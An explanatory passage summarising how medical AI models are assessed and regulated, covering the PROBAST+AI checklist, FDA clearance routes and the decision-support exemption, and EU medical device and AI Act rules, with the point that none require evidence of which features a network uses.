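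PROBAST+AI has 16 questions for judging how researchers developed a model and 18 for how they tested it, covering patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis. The questions can expose a predictor that wouldn't be available when doctors use the model, but they don't require evidence of which features a trained network relies on. In a 2026 editorial, Cabitza and colleagues similarly want journals to insist on external validation, robustness tests, and reports of calibration and uncertainty, but they don't ask for explanations.

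In the United States, most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. This usually requires evidence of performance, but seldom a randomised trial. Manufacturers can agree with the Food and Drug Administration in advance on how they will update a model and test each new version.

Since 2016, American law has exempted some programs that advise doctors from device regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Companies can still sell programs that fail this condition, but the Food and Drug Administration regulates them as devices. The exemption never covers software that analyses medical images, even if doctors can review the basis for its output.

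Manufacturers can sell a neural network as a medical device in the European Union without proving that it uses the right evidence, and this will remain true when the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already requires clinical evidence of safety and performance, and manufacturers must keep collecting data after a device goes on sale. The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight in high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. It also requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. These AI Act requirements don't yet apply to medical devices.
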